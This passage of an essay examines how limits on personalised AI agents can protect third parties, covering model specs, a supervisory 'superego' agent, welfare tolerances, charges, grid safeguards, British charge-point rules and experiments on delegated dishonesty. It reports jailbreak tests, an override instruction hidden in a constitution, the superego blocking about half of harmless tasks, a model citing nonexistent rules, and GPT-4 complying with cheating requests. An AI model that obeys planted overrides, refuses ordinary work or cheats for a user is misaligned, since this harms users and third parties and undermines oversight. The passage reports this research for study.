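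Mill did not count every loss as a harm. The winner of a competitive examination gains from the losers' disappointment, but Mill thought the losers had no right to be spared it unless the winner had used fraud, treachery or force. His harm principle therefore depends on a prior list of interests that deserve protection. That list includes bodily safety and property, but people have never agreed whether it includes a minute of a stranger's time.

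In a 2023 draft, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed three tiers of control over personalised language models. Governments would forbid some outputs everywhere, companies could add restrictions for their own products, and users could tailor whatever remained. In their 2024 article on the subject, they treat what the limits should be and who should set them as open questions.

### Where developers draw the line

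OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, has a similar layered structure. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Each principle also has a level of authority. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) explains that root-level instructions come only from the Spec, so neither developers nor users can change them. Users can override a user-level principle explicitly, and context alone can override a guideline.

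The Spec's 29 October 2026 version protects third parties partly through root-level rules. Mowshowitz notes that its explanation of these rules now emphasises preventing the model from exposing private personal information or breaking the law. A user therefore cannot have the model publish a stranger's medical records. OpenAI also added a note that the model should not get round a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly, which matters when one agent can hire another. Care, one of the Spec's five values, includes attending to the circumstances of the people an action affects.

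According to its changelog, the same update also made "Control and communicate side effects" a user-level principle. A user can now tell the model not to limit its side effects, even though many of them fall on other people. Mowshowitz regrets the change but relays an assessment by Claude Opus, an AI model, that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. At the root level, OpenAI tells the model to "treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if the task looks like a simulation. This instruction helps an agent notice a harm but does not specify how much weight to give it.

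In the previous year's Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the model to obey users and developers except where an instruction falls into "specific categories that require refusal or safe completion". Categories work well for violence, but they don't cover a request to drive faster or to charge a car at six in the evening. OpenAI now relies more on judgement for such cases, and says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to cope with "situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

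Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic sets the outer bounds, businesses that build on Claude (operators) adjust the defaults within them, and users adjust further as far as the operator allows. A few hard constraints hold whatever anyone instructs, including a ban on helping to attack power grids. For everything else, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh possible harms to third parties by their likelihood and severity and by the number of people affected, and to put ethics above helpfulness when the two conflict. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec.

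If enough households charge their cars at the busiest hour, they could overload the grid, although none of them is attacking it. Both documents leave this kind of harm to the model's judgement, and neither company gives a numerical limit.

### A universal floor under personal rules

*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that separates the user's values from the limits more explicitly. The "superego", named after Freud's term for the conscience, is a second AI agent that checks the first agent's plans.

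The user first chooses one or more "constitutions", which are sets of rules such as a vegan lifestyle, Jewish dietary law or suitability for schoolchildren, and sets a dial for each from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute mandate). When the working agent proposes an action, the software intercepts it before it takes effect. The superego checks the action against the chosen constitutions at their dialled levels, and against a "universal ethical floor" that rules out overtly harmful, unethical or illegal conduct whatever the dial settings. It can then allow the action, block it, suggest an alternative or ask the user.

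The dial sets how strictly the agent follows the user's own rules, while w sets how much weight it gives to others. A vegan who turns the dial to 5 restricts only her own dinner, but a driver who wrote a constitution about punctuality and did the same would make things worse for everyone else on the road, and only the floor could stop him. Unless users happen to choose considerate constitutions, the floor is the only protection for third parties.

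Watson and colleagues measured how well the floor works without personal constitutions. They first used prompts that people had written to trick models into ignoring their safeguards. With the floor in place, the share that produced harmful answers fell from 9.1 to 2.1 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.7 percent to almost zero for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a second test, which gave agents harmful tasks such as fraud and harassment, the superego raised Gemini's refusal rate from 52.6 to 99.4 percent.

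The superego also blocked about 52 percent of harmless tasks when first tested with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which refused only 2.3 percent on its own. Watson and colleagues then rewrote the floor in plain language, telling the superego, for example, to assume that users are authorised to use accounts they can access. The final version refused 2.27 percent of harmless tasks. It refused 96.6 percent of harmful ones, compared with 72 percent without the superego. The 100 percent refusal rate they highlight for this model came from a different configuration. They avoided writing rules for particular prompts, but they revised the floor after seeing results on the same benchmark, so it may perform worse on new tasks.

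People could disagree about where to draw the line even here, where the harms are fairly blatant. Watson and colleagues reviewed 19 cases in which an intermediate version had refused a task that the benchmark labelled harmless. They judged 11 refusals right, 5 wrong and 3 debatable. The final version allowed a request to write and promote a blog post accusing a company of spying, because the user might have evidence. MJ Rathbun's post about Shambaugh might have passed the same check.

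There is much less evidence on the personal part of the design. When Watson and colleagues gave the model 28 constitutions and asked it to plan a picnic, it used only a few and justified its choices by citing constitutions that did not exist. They have proposed settling conflicts between constitutions by multiplying the importance of each broken rule by the severity of the breach and minimising the total, but this method is still theoretical.

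Elessar, a framework that Nirav Ajmeri and colleagues presented in 2020, handles the user's values and the protection of others together. An Elessar agent combines the value preferences of the people its action affects and looks for an acceptable compromise. Suppose a user wants to post a group photo, and two friends in it care about their privacy. A superego would allow the post unless it broke a rule, whereas an Elessar agent would weigh the friends' wishes even if no rule was broken. This protects interests too small for any floor to cover, but it leaves the user with less control. The agent must also find out what the others value, which is much easier among friends than among ten thousand drivers.

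### A tolerance for the cost to others

A limit can also be a number. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose the behaviour of one AI model that affects many people who disagree. It models each person's preferences as a weighted sum of measurable features of the outcome. The designer gives each person a share of total welfare, then looks for the outcome with the highest total, but can add constraints that rule out some outcomes.

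One constraint limits externalities. Accommodating person n must not lower the average welfare of everybody else by more than a tolerance, bₙ, compared with a reference outcome. Let Uₙ(x) be person n's welfare under outcome x, let sₙ be that person's share (the shares add up to 1), and let x₀ be the reference. The average welfare of everyone except n is

U₋ₙ(x) = Σ sₘUₘ(x) / (1 − sₙ), summing over every person m other than n.

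The designer then chooses x to

maximise Σ sₙUₙ(x), subject to U₋ₙ(x) ≥ U₋ₙ(x₀) − bₙ for every n.

With bₙ = 0, the others' average may not fall at all. If bₙ is very large, the constraint has no effect.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have equal shares and live on the same overloaded power line. Ann's car can charge at three speeds, and slow charging is the reference:

| Ann's charging speed | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total | Average of Ben and Cara |
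|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | +5 | −1 | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| Fast | +12 | −3 | −3 | +6 | −3 |

Fast charging has the highest total, so even an agent with w = 1 would choose it. But if everyone's tolerance is 1, fast charging is ruled out because it lowers Ben and Cara's average by 3. Medium charging only just passes and becomes the best permitted choice. The three neighbours together give up 3 units of welfare so that Ben and Cara lose less.

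The limit lowers Ann's influence relative to her neighbours'. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when a person's limit affects the result, it has the same effect as giving everyone else more weight. In the example, medium charging would win without any limit if Ben and Cara each counted twice as much as Ann, because fast charging would score 12 − 2 × 6 = 0 and medium charging would score 5 − 2 × 2 = 1. With the limit, Ann's agent acts as if its w were 2, and any value between 1.75 and 2.5 would give the same result.

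An average can hide a large loss. If medium charging left Ben 4 better off and Cara 6 worse off, their average would still be −1 and the option would pass. Among 101 people with equal shares, one neighbour could lose 100 if the other 99 lost nothing. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a floor under each person's welfare, which would prevent this. The floor gives more weight to the person who would otherwise suffer, whereas the externality limit reduces the relative weight of the person whose wishes cause the suffering.

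A test of the floors, but not the externality limit, used real preferences from 2,387 people who compared answers from language models. Under three methods without floors, including the standard way of training a model on pooled human ratings, some people ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare. Most of that loss occurred because a few people's floors pulled the model away from what everyone else preferred, so protecting one third party can leave others worse off.

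### Small costs that add up

In a shared system, almost every act leaves someone else worse off. Each car that enters a busy road slows the others a little. A limit that allowed no delay compared with an empty road would stop everyone from driving. Any workable limit must therefore permit some harm, and the permitted harms can add up to a serious one.

Imagine 10,000 drivers whose agents can each save their user 30 seconds by driving more aggressively, while delaying every other driver by 0.01 seconds. A limit that only forbids an agent from delaying another driver by a second or more would allow this. But if every agent does it, each driver gains 30 seconds and loses about 100, so everyone arrives about 70 seconds later.

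Applying the threshold to each victim's loss separately is a mistake, because one aggressive trip delays its victims by about 100 seconds in total, more than three times what its driver gains. But limiting the total harm that each agent causes may not be enough either. In the five-person example at the start, one act lowers the others' average by 5. If the limit allows that much harm and every agent causes it, everyone loses 10.

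The externality limit avoids this when a single designer applies it to everyone's behaviour together. If all five agents act, everybody is 10 below the reference, so a tolerance of 5 rules out that outcome. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume such a designer because they are choosing one model for the whole population. When thousands of agents have personal settings, no one applies the limit to all of them together. Each agent can check only its own action, not what the others are about to do.

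One remedy is to divide the total harm that the system can bear among the agents. If a power line can absorb 1,000 units of extra demand, 500 agents can have 2 units each, but 5,000 agents can have only 0.2. The limit has to tighten whenever more agents join. A limit set this way is a quota on use, which, like prices and caps, governs the system instead of the agents' values.

Another remedy is to ask what would happen if everybody used the same setting. This test correctly rules out the selfish setting in the five-person case, but it can forbid too much. Suppose 20 of 1,000 households want to charge their cars at three in the morning, and the grid has trouble only if 300 do. The test would stop those 20 even though their charging would cause no trouble.

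A better question is how many people are likely to use the setting. Anthropic's constitution similarly suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given request, and choosing the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. Anthropic has dangerous requests in mind, where senders differ in their intentions. For congestion, an agent would also need to estimate how many others are about to make the same choice.

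A fixed tolerance has the further drawback of treating trivial and vital purposes alike. If Ann has to drive to a hospital, fast charging might be worth 100 to her instead of 12, yet a tolerance of 1 would still forbid it. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe an alternative, which they call "public spirit", that accepts a larger loss to one person when everyone's average gain is larger. It uses a number γ between 0 and 1 and requires, for each person, that

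(1 − γ) × that person's loss ≤ γ × the average gain across everyone.

With γ = 0.5, nobody may lose more than the average gain. On an ordinary day, fast charging produces an average gain of 2 but Ben loses 3, so the rule forbids it. In the emergency, the average gain is about 31, so the rule allows it.

The weakness of this rule is that Ann can call every day an emergency. Under the fixed tolerance, her limit depends only on what the others lose, so she cannot loosen it by exaggerating her needs. But Ben and Cara could tighten it by exaggerating their losses.

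Honest answers may also be too unreliable to use. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated twice how much including each person's preferences helped or hurt every other person, using a different random half of everyone's answers each time. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90 for choices about who should receive a kidney, where each participant had made about 480 comparisons, but only 0.08 for dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, where each had made about 69. A regulator who used the self-driving car estimates to decide who was harming whom would be relying mostly on noise. Physical effects such as delays and voltage drops are easier to measure, so numerical limits are more promising for roads and grids than for moral disagreements.

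### The choice of reference point

Whether an act exceeds a limit also depends on what the regulator compares it with. Suppose Ann has always charged her car fast, and the regulator uses this as the reference. By definition, her fast charging then does the neighbours no harm. A switch to slow charging would even break Ben's limit, because the average welfare of Ann and Cara would fall from 4.5 to 0. Using existing behaviour as the reference therefore rewards whoever adopted a selfish setting first.

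If each year's outcome becomes the reference for the next year, a tolerance of 1 lets the others lose 1 every year, or 20 over two decades. A permanent reference would cap the loss at 1, but it would become less meaningful as the population grows and the roads change.

The baseline for comparison also affects the argument about participation. A self-driving car with a selfish setting may benefit strangers compared with a human driver, yet harm them compared with the same car on an altruistic setting. The second comparison is the right one for judging the setting, but the first also matters if the owner would otherwise go back to driving.

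Wojtowicz and colleagues leave the choice of reference point open, and for the public-spirit rule they suggest the status quo or a model that chooses at random. In many shared systems, a more natural reference point is what other people are entitled to expect. Drivers can expect others to obey the speed limit, and a household can expect enough power for its lights. The losers in Mill's examination have no complaint because no one owed them a pass. These entitlements come from law and custom, which often don't cover agents. For example, no traffic code specifies how often a car may change lanes to save its owner a minute.

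### Who may set the limits

Whoever chooses the tolerance and the reference decides how much harm strangers have to accept. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that these choices "concentrate power in whoever sets them" and say they do not address who should make them. They point out that ordinary training already distributes harm across people without anyone stating the terms. People can at least contest a number that is stated explicitly.

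Developers now set most of the limits for general-purpose agents. They know their models best and can change them quickly. Their authority to set limits on the most serious harms is not very controversial, because hardly anyone wants an agent that helps attack a power grid. They have a weaker claim to set limits that trade one person's time or money against another's, because they sell to the users and not to the third parties.

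OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Publishing the Spec helps people understand the limits, but OpenAI still writes them. It used one line in a changelog to let users adjust the control of side effects, and the people who might bear those side effects had no vote. Developers around the world have begun to publish model specs, but Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance on how to write them.

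The superego has the same weakness, because a universal floor that users cannot change gives no protection against whoever can edit it. In one test, Watson and colleagues hid an instruction in a constitution telling the superego to override certain requests and have the working agent write a poem about trees. After users had triggered the instruction several times in quick succession, the superego began to refuse, apparently treating the repetition as manipulation. When the researchers edited the universal floor to permit such overrides, the superego complied at once.

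Legislators and regulators have a better claim to set limits on everyday harms, because the people who cause those harms and the people who suffer them can both vote. Governments already limit driving speeds and factory noise. But they act slowly, and their authority ends at the border, while an agent can publish an attack on someone in another country within minutes. They also need a way to check which settings agents are running.

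In a small system, the users could set the limit themselves. Residents of an apartment building who share a few car chargers could vote on it, and each would have reason to choose a fair limit, since anyone might be in a hurry one week and kept waiting the next. This works only if the same people cause and bear the harm. Someone who lives beside a motorway but owns no car would have no say in a vote among drivers, so a public authority needs to limit the traffic noise.

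## The case for governing the system instead of the agents

Supporters of governing the system would let users set their agents as they like, provided that whoever runs the shared system charges for the harm the agents cause or blocks the most harmful actions. For example, a public authority can make a motorway quieter by charging drivers to use it at night or closing it to the loudest vehicles. It doesn't need to change any car's settings or ask how much each owner cares about the people living nearby. Korinek and Balwit list markets and "architecture" alongside laws and social norms as ways to make AI systems serve society. A charge works through a market, and a physical block is a form of architecture.

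### A charge equal to the harm

Economists call a charge equal to the cost that an action imposes on others a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou. Its effect on an agent follows from the rule for w, under which the agent minimises its user's cost plus w times everyone else's costs. Suppose w is 0, but the user has to pay the charge. The charge is now one of the user's costs, so the agent minimises

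user's other costs + charge = user's other costs + 1 × (sum of everyone else's costs).

An agent with w = 1 and no charge minimises the same quantity. In the five-person example, the user gains 10 if the agent acts, and the other four people lose 20 in total. A charge of 20 would leave the user 10 worse off, so even a completely selfish agent does not act. If each of the others loses only 2, the charge is 8, and the agent acts because its user still gains 2. The operator can then use the 8 to compensate the other four in full, which no value of w could do.

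A fee also avoids two weaknesses of fixed limits. The aggressive driver who delays 10,000 others by a hundredth of a second each would pay for all of that lost time. And Ann could charge her car fast in an emergency by paying the 6 that her neighbours Ben and Cara lose. She would gain nothing by calling every day an emergency, because she would pay 6 each time. But she would also pay to charge fast on ordinary days, because it is worth 12 to her. Unlike a limit, the fee does not keep her neighbours' losses small, and they are worse off unless the operator passes the money on to them.

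The size of the charge also matters. If it covers only a fraction of the harm, a selfish agent behaves as if w equaled that fraction. In the original five-person case, a charge covering 40 percent of the harm is 8, less than the gain of 10, so all five agents act and everyone ends up worse off.

Altruistic settings cause the opposite error. An agent with w = 0.5 that also faces the full charge counts other people's losses one and a half times. If those losses total 8, it counts them as 12 and gives up a gain of 10, even though the gain exceeds the actual losses. This overcounting disappears if the operator pays the charge to the people who lost and the agent takes that into account, since they then have no net loss. An altruistic setting is therefore at best unnecessary when the charge is correct.

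### Hard limits on a power grid

Even if everyone pays the right price on average, too many people may use a cable at once and overload it. An operator can prevent this by checking the physical result of trades before carrying them out. *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (Jadhav and More, 2026) combines such a check with a market in EqGrid, a simulation of Budapest households that trade electricity with one another.

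Every six hours, a language model reads a summary of how heavily energy bills weigh on the households. It then sets a maximum and minimum price, a subsidy for poorer households and a carbon allowance for each home, but it never controls any equipment. Trading agents, each managing a home battery, bid in an hourly auction within that price range. A conventional program then calculates the voltages and line loads that the trades would produce. If a voltage would stray more than 5 percent from its normal level, or a line would exceed its thermal limit, the program scales back everyone's power flows by the same factor until the result is safe.

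The simulated grid had no limit violations with this safety layer and 55 without it. The design guarantees zero violations with the layer, so the more informative result is the 55, which shows that price limits alone did not keep the trades safe. Jadhav and More call the version without the safety layer "direct LLM control", but the comparison shows the effect of removing the layer and gives little evidence of how well a language model would run a grid.

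The safety layer protects the cables but does not distribute the cuts fairly. It scales everyone back by the same factor, so a household with modest needs loses the same share as one whose agent helped cause the overload. Selfish settings could therefore still harm neighbours. Jadhav and More did not test this, since all their trading agents shared one trained policy.

The study measured how the language model's decisions affected poorer households. Households spent an average of 24.7 percent of their income on energy without intervention and 17.7 percent when the language model set the policy. Inequality in this burden, measured by a Gini coefficient (0 means that everyone spends the same share), fell from 0.351 to 0.305. A simple hand-written rule lowered it to 0.330, but five runs were too few to establish that the model reduced inequality more than the rule did.

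Almost all the variation in inequality came from the size of the subsidy, which nobody in the simulation had to pay for. The results also cover only one winter day. They show that a language model can choose a helpful subsidy when it costs nothing, but not that it can balance the interests of those who receive the subsidy and those who pay for it.

### Rules that are harder to change

EqGrid's price limits change every six hours, while its voltage limits stay fixed. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, proposes a way to decide which rules should be easy to change in buildings where owners, tenants and grid companies all have agents. The parties can change ordinary rules, such as tariffs, by agreement. Changing an entrenched rule requires notice, consent from every class of party and human approval. A rule should be entrenched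 if the worst-case harm to absent people from letting the parties present change it is greater than the harm from making it hard to change.

Ghoroghi illustrates this with an office building on a summer afternoon. A grid company's agent offers to pay the building to use 120 kW less between two and four o'clock. The payment rises with the reduction, so the building operator's agent proposes to save 150 kW by letting the rooms get warmer. The tenant's agent agrees to raise the usual limit from 26 to 27°C. An entrenched limit of 28°C protects occupants who have no part in the bargain and may be especially vulnerable to heat.

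A separate program, the verifier, predicts that the rooms will reach 27.5°C. With a 1.2-degree margin of error, the temperature could reach 28.7°C, so the verifier blocks the command. The operator's agent then proposes saving only 120 kW and cooling the building beforehand. The new prediction is 26.7°C, or 27.9°C with the margin, and the verifier approves the plan 47 seconds after the original request. The occupants' protection does not depend on the values of the operator's agent, so the agent can be as selfish as before.

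The verifier adds the margin only when it checks entrenched rules. The parties who agreed to the 27°C limit can include the risk of a slightly warmer room in their price, but the other occupants cannot. Ghoroghi would block commands only where the harm is immediate, the victims cannot renegotiate, and the verifier can check in time. Carbon emissions do not meet these conditions because they are hard to forecast, so Ghoroghi would measure them afterwards and penalise persistent overruns.

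Nobody has yet shown that this would work in a real building. Ghoroghi chose the 1.2-degree margin for illustration and notes that real margins are often larger. With a 2-degree margin, the verifier would have blocked the second plan too. Each command the verifier approves also leaves less shared capacity for the next, so agents have a reason to submit theirs early. A charge for using spare capacity could discourage this, which suggests that hard limits work best together with prices.

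### Payments and agents that learn

The calculation for the five-person example assumed that agents know the charge and respond to it at once. Agents that learn from experience may behave differently. Shao, Inoue and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Participation Under Statically Equivalent Incentives in Distributed Demand Response Systems*, simulated five home batteries whose owners could offer to help during two hours of high electricity demand. A battery that took part alone lost about 5 cents a day, because its share of the work cost more than it earned. A battery that joined at least one other gained 6 or 7 cents. It was therefore a Nash equilibrium for all five to stay out, even though they would all have gained by joining together.

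To get them started, Shao and colleagues added a bonus of about 20 cents for a lone participant, which disappears once the others have offered 9 kW between them. They compared two versions. The gradual bonus shrinks in proportion to what the others have offered, while the all-or-nothing bonus stays at its full value until the others reach 9 kW. Both pass the same five checks. They leave the use of the batteries, the payments and the incentive to report honestly unchanged when everyone takes part, and they need the same two minimum amounts to attract a lone participant. But these checks cover only the cases where nobody or everybody takes part. In between, the two versions pay a newcomer quite different amounts:

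| Others already taking part | No bonus (cents) | Gradual bonus (cents) | All-or-nothing bonus (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.9 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 20.6 | 26.7 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 14.4 | 26.6 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 23.8 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The simulated owners did not know these figures. Each kept a running average of what its own choices had earned and chose at random, only moderately favouring options with higher averages. Every owner began with the false belief that staying out was worth 20 cents, and gave that belief the weight of 2,000 observations. Shao and colleagues counted a run as reaching full participation if every owner finally rated honest participation above its other options. After 8,000 rounds, the all-or-nothing bonus had produced full participation in all 96 runs and the gradual bonus in none. With the gradual bonus, an owner who joined two others earned 14.4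 cents, less than it thought it could get by staying out, so any preference for taking part did not last.

This depends heavily on the starting belief. When the owners thought that staying out was worth only 10 cents, the gradual bonus also worked, and when they started without a bias towards staying out, no bonus was needed. Every version also reached full participation within 96,000 rounds. But each round represents a day with a demand event. Even with one event every day, 8,000 rounds would take 22 years and 96,000 would take 263, which is too long for an operator to wait for its incentives to start working.

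Operators should therefore test charges and payments before relying on them, using agents that learn, including some with mistaken beliefs. They could also tell each agent what its other options would have earned. When Shao and colleagues did this with a different learning rule, the success rate of the gradual bonus rose from 20 to 100 percent. An agent built on a language model might work this out by reading the payment rules, but Shao and colleagues tested only simple learners.

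### Britain's rules for charging cars

Britain already regulates how some devices use a shared system. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* apply to charge points sold for homes and workplaces, and their requirement for smart functions took effect in June 2022. They require sellers to supply charge points with two default settings that protect the grid, both of which the owner can override, but they set no price.

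The first default schedules charging outside peak hours, which the regulations define as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays. Owners can accept, change or remove this schedule when they first use the charge point, and they can change or remove it later. They can also override it for a single charge. A charge point sold with an agreement to adjust its demand for the grid can follow that agreement instead.

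The second default is a random delay of up to 10 minutes whenever the charge point is about to start charging or change its power. A minister presenting the rules warned that many charge points might otherwise switch at once when electricity prices fall, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2021). If 100,000 cars each began to draw 7 kW at the same moment, demand would jump by 700 MW. If they started evenly over 10 minutes, demand would still rise by 700 MW, but at about 1.2 MW a second, which would give the grid time to adjust.

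The Department for Transport's *Electric Vehicle Smart Charging* (2021), the government's response to a public consultation, gives the reasons for the overrides. Many respondents supported the delay but feared that it would annoy users, and asked for a way to cancel it. The government had also decided not to force anyone to use smart charging, so the off-peak schedule is mainly for people who would otherwise never think about it. Some respondents warned that if the law specified off-peak hours, everyone might start charging together and create a second peak. The government therefore defined only the peak hours and let sellers choose different schedules.

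An owner cannot override either default where this might endanger someone's health or safety. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) describes this restriction as a precaution, since there was little evidence that smart functions made charging more dangerous. The restriction does not cover ordinary strain on the grid, so users may override the defaults for their own convenience without paying a fee. The grid is protected only if most of them leave the defaults alone.

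That protection had a gap. The regulations say that the owner must be able to cancel the delay "at each relevant time" and that the delay will not operate if the owner has overridden it, but they don't say how long an override lasts. Some companies took this to mean that users could switch off the delay permanently, according to the UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025). The government proposed replacement rules under which an override lasts for one charging session, so a driver in a hurry could still skip the delay but would have to choose to do so each time. It expected the first changes to charge point rules in the last quarter of 2026.

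In 2021 the Department for Transport estimated that the regulations would bring benefits of £300 million to £1.1 billion by 2050, mostly through lower electricity system costs, and cost industry £10 million to £260 million. It also acknowledged in its consultation response that rules for devices alone could not secure the grid, and that the companies controlling the devices would need regulating too.

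### Where charges and blocks fall short

Fees and automatic blocks are much less useful for harms to reputation or privacy than for congestion. Electricity is unusually easy to measure, and a British charge point must be able to report its power every second, accurate to within 10 percent. MJ Rathbun's operator could not have measured in advance how much a hostile blog post would harm Scott Shambaugh, and a filter would have had to distinguish an unfair attack from legitimate criticism. A court could award damages afterwards, but only if Shambaugh could find the anonymous operator and afford to sue.

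Even with good meters, an operator may not know how much people mind a loss, so Ben could exaggerate how much he minds to get more compensation from Ann. Ghoroghi cites a 1983 proof by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no trading scheme can in general ensure that every worthwhile deal happens, that both sides take part willingly, and that no outside money is needed. If Ann had to buy Ben's consent each time, some sensible deals would fail or someone else would have to subsidise them.

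Charges also favour people who can afford to pay. A wealthy driver may pay 20 to save a few minutes, while a poorly paid carer with an urgent journey cannot. Korinek and Balwit point out that maximising the total value of consumption ignores how it is distributed. Charges also favour people who can change their habits. The UK government estimates that households that use little electricity at peak times could save over £200 a year on a tariff that follows market prices, and that drivers who charge at home can save around £330 through smart charging. Someone without a car who has to heat a flat at six in the evening gets neither saving. An operator could return the revenue from charges in equal shares, which would help poorer households without weakening anyone's incentive to avoid the peak.

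Finally, operators have their own interests. A company that keeps the revenue from congestion charges may earn less if it builds enough capacity to end the congestion. Jadhav and More warn that someone could tune a market like theirs to extract money from households instead of protecting them. A company that controls thousands of charge points can also do far more damage than any single user, and the proposed British rules exempt devices from the random delay while the devices are following such a company's instructions. Ofgem, the energy regulator, therefore proposes in its consultation *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* to license these companies, under regulations that it expects to take effect by March 2027.

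Honest operators make mistakes too. In a separate test, Shao and colleagues deliberately swapped two batteries' offers in one round. Every message arrived correctly, but four of the five owners received the wrong payment, and the error was still distorting what they had learned when the test ended 20 rounds later. Ghoroghi notes that a verifier's wrong approvals are easier to see than its wrong refusals, because a thermometer will show an overheated room, but nobody can measure what would have happened if a blocked command had gone through. Ghoroghi would log every decision, let users appeal to independent human auditors, and compensate people for the verifier's errors, though who should pay that compensation is still an open question.

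## What people choose when others bear the cost

To learn whether people choose considerate settings, researchers have asked them which cars they would buy and paid them to instruct agents. The results seem to depend on how people express their choice and whether they share in the harm.

### The car people want others to buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents about self-driving cars that cannot avoid a crash. In the first, 76 percent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23 percent approved of the sacrifice if it would save a single pedestrian. An agent with w = 1 would be indifferent between the passenger and the single pedestrian, so most participants did not ask passengers to put strangers above themselves.

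Participants were much less keen to own such a car. The third survey asked them to imagine riding with someone else, such as a family member, and rate how likely they were to buy two kinds of car. The median rating was 19 out of 100 for a car that would minimise deaths and 50 for one that would protect its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. Someone who prefers the second car when it would kill 20 people to save two has a w below 0.1.

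In the fourth survey, participants applied different standards to themselves and to others when they divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but only 33 as a car to buy. Gogoll and Müller's argument for a common setting relies on this temptation to favor oneself.

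However, participants tended to oppose legally enforcing the sacrifice, with average support below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario of the fifth survey. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation might cause more deaths than it prevents by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

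This partly supports the argument about participation, but a rating of 21 does not mean that 21 percent of people would buy the car. The survey also drew attention to a very rare kind of death, at a time when nobody could buy a fully self-driving car, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that opinions may change. Participants gave up nothing by answering as they did, just as households gave up nothing by saying they would accept discomfort for the sake of the grid.

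### Three ways to make a machine cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues gave people a financial reason to be selfish in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). They ran 13 experiments, with more than 8,000 participants in total according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

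In the basic task, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others instructed a simple program to do it, in one of three ways. They could write a rule for each face of the die, such as "if it shows 2, report 6". They could choose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from: an honest set, one with some inflated numbers, or one with only sixes. Or they could set a goal on a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

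| How participants reported the rolls | Did cheating require them to specify a false number? | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Yes | 95% |
| Through rules | Yes | About 75% |
| Through examples | No | About 50% |
| Through a goal | No | About 15% |

In the first experiment, 597 people were each assigned one of these methods. In the second, which had 801 people, those in the three machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment.

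Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's discomfort with seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if it shows 2, report 6" cannot avoid knowing that this is a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. This does not explain everything, because honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected.

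Fewer people may have meant to cheat than the dial result suggests. Only the position at the "accuracy" end counted as honest, and moving one notch away from it would have earned roughly 4 extra cents if the notches were evenly spaced. Some participants may have seen such a move as a reasonable compromise between two goals. But changing the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" gave similar results. Cheating to the fullest extent is also hard to describe as a compromise, and according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so.

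Many value settings are more like the dial than the rules. A Tesla driver who sets an exact speed offset has to specify how far above the speed limit the car should go, while one who selects the Hurry profile does not. If the result carries over to driving, replacing the number with named profiles may have made inconsiderate choices easier. This is only a guess, since nobody in these experiments was driving, but a carmaker could test it cheaply by giving some drivers a number and others a profile.

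Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding controls that let people claim not to know how a machine will interpret their instructions. For example, a car could tell the driver how many extra lane changes it is likely to make under a given driving profile. Users would still be free to choose, but it would be harder to overlook the effect on other people.

### Requests that machines carry out

People can also instruct an agent in words. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 participants to write instructions for the die-roll task, once for a chatbot and once for a human agent. Participants reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the share with explicit rules. There was no clear evidence that participants asked the chatbot to cheat more than the human.

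Köbis and colleagues recruited another 975 people to act as human agents, who could earn a bonus by doing what the writer of the instructions wanted. When asked to cheat as much as possible, the human agents complied 42 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4 did so 93 percent of the time.

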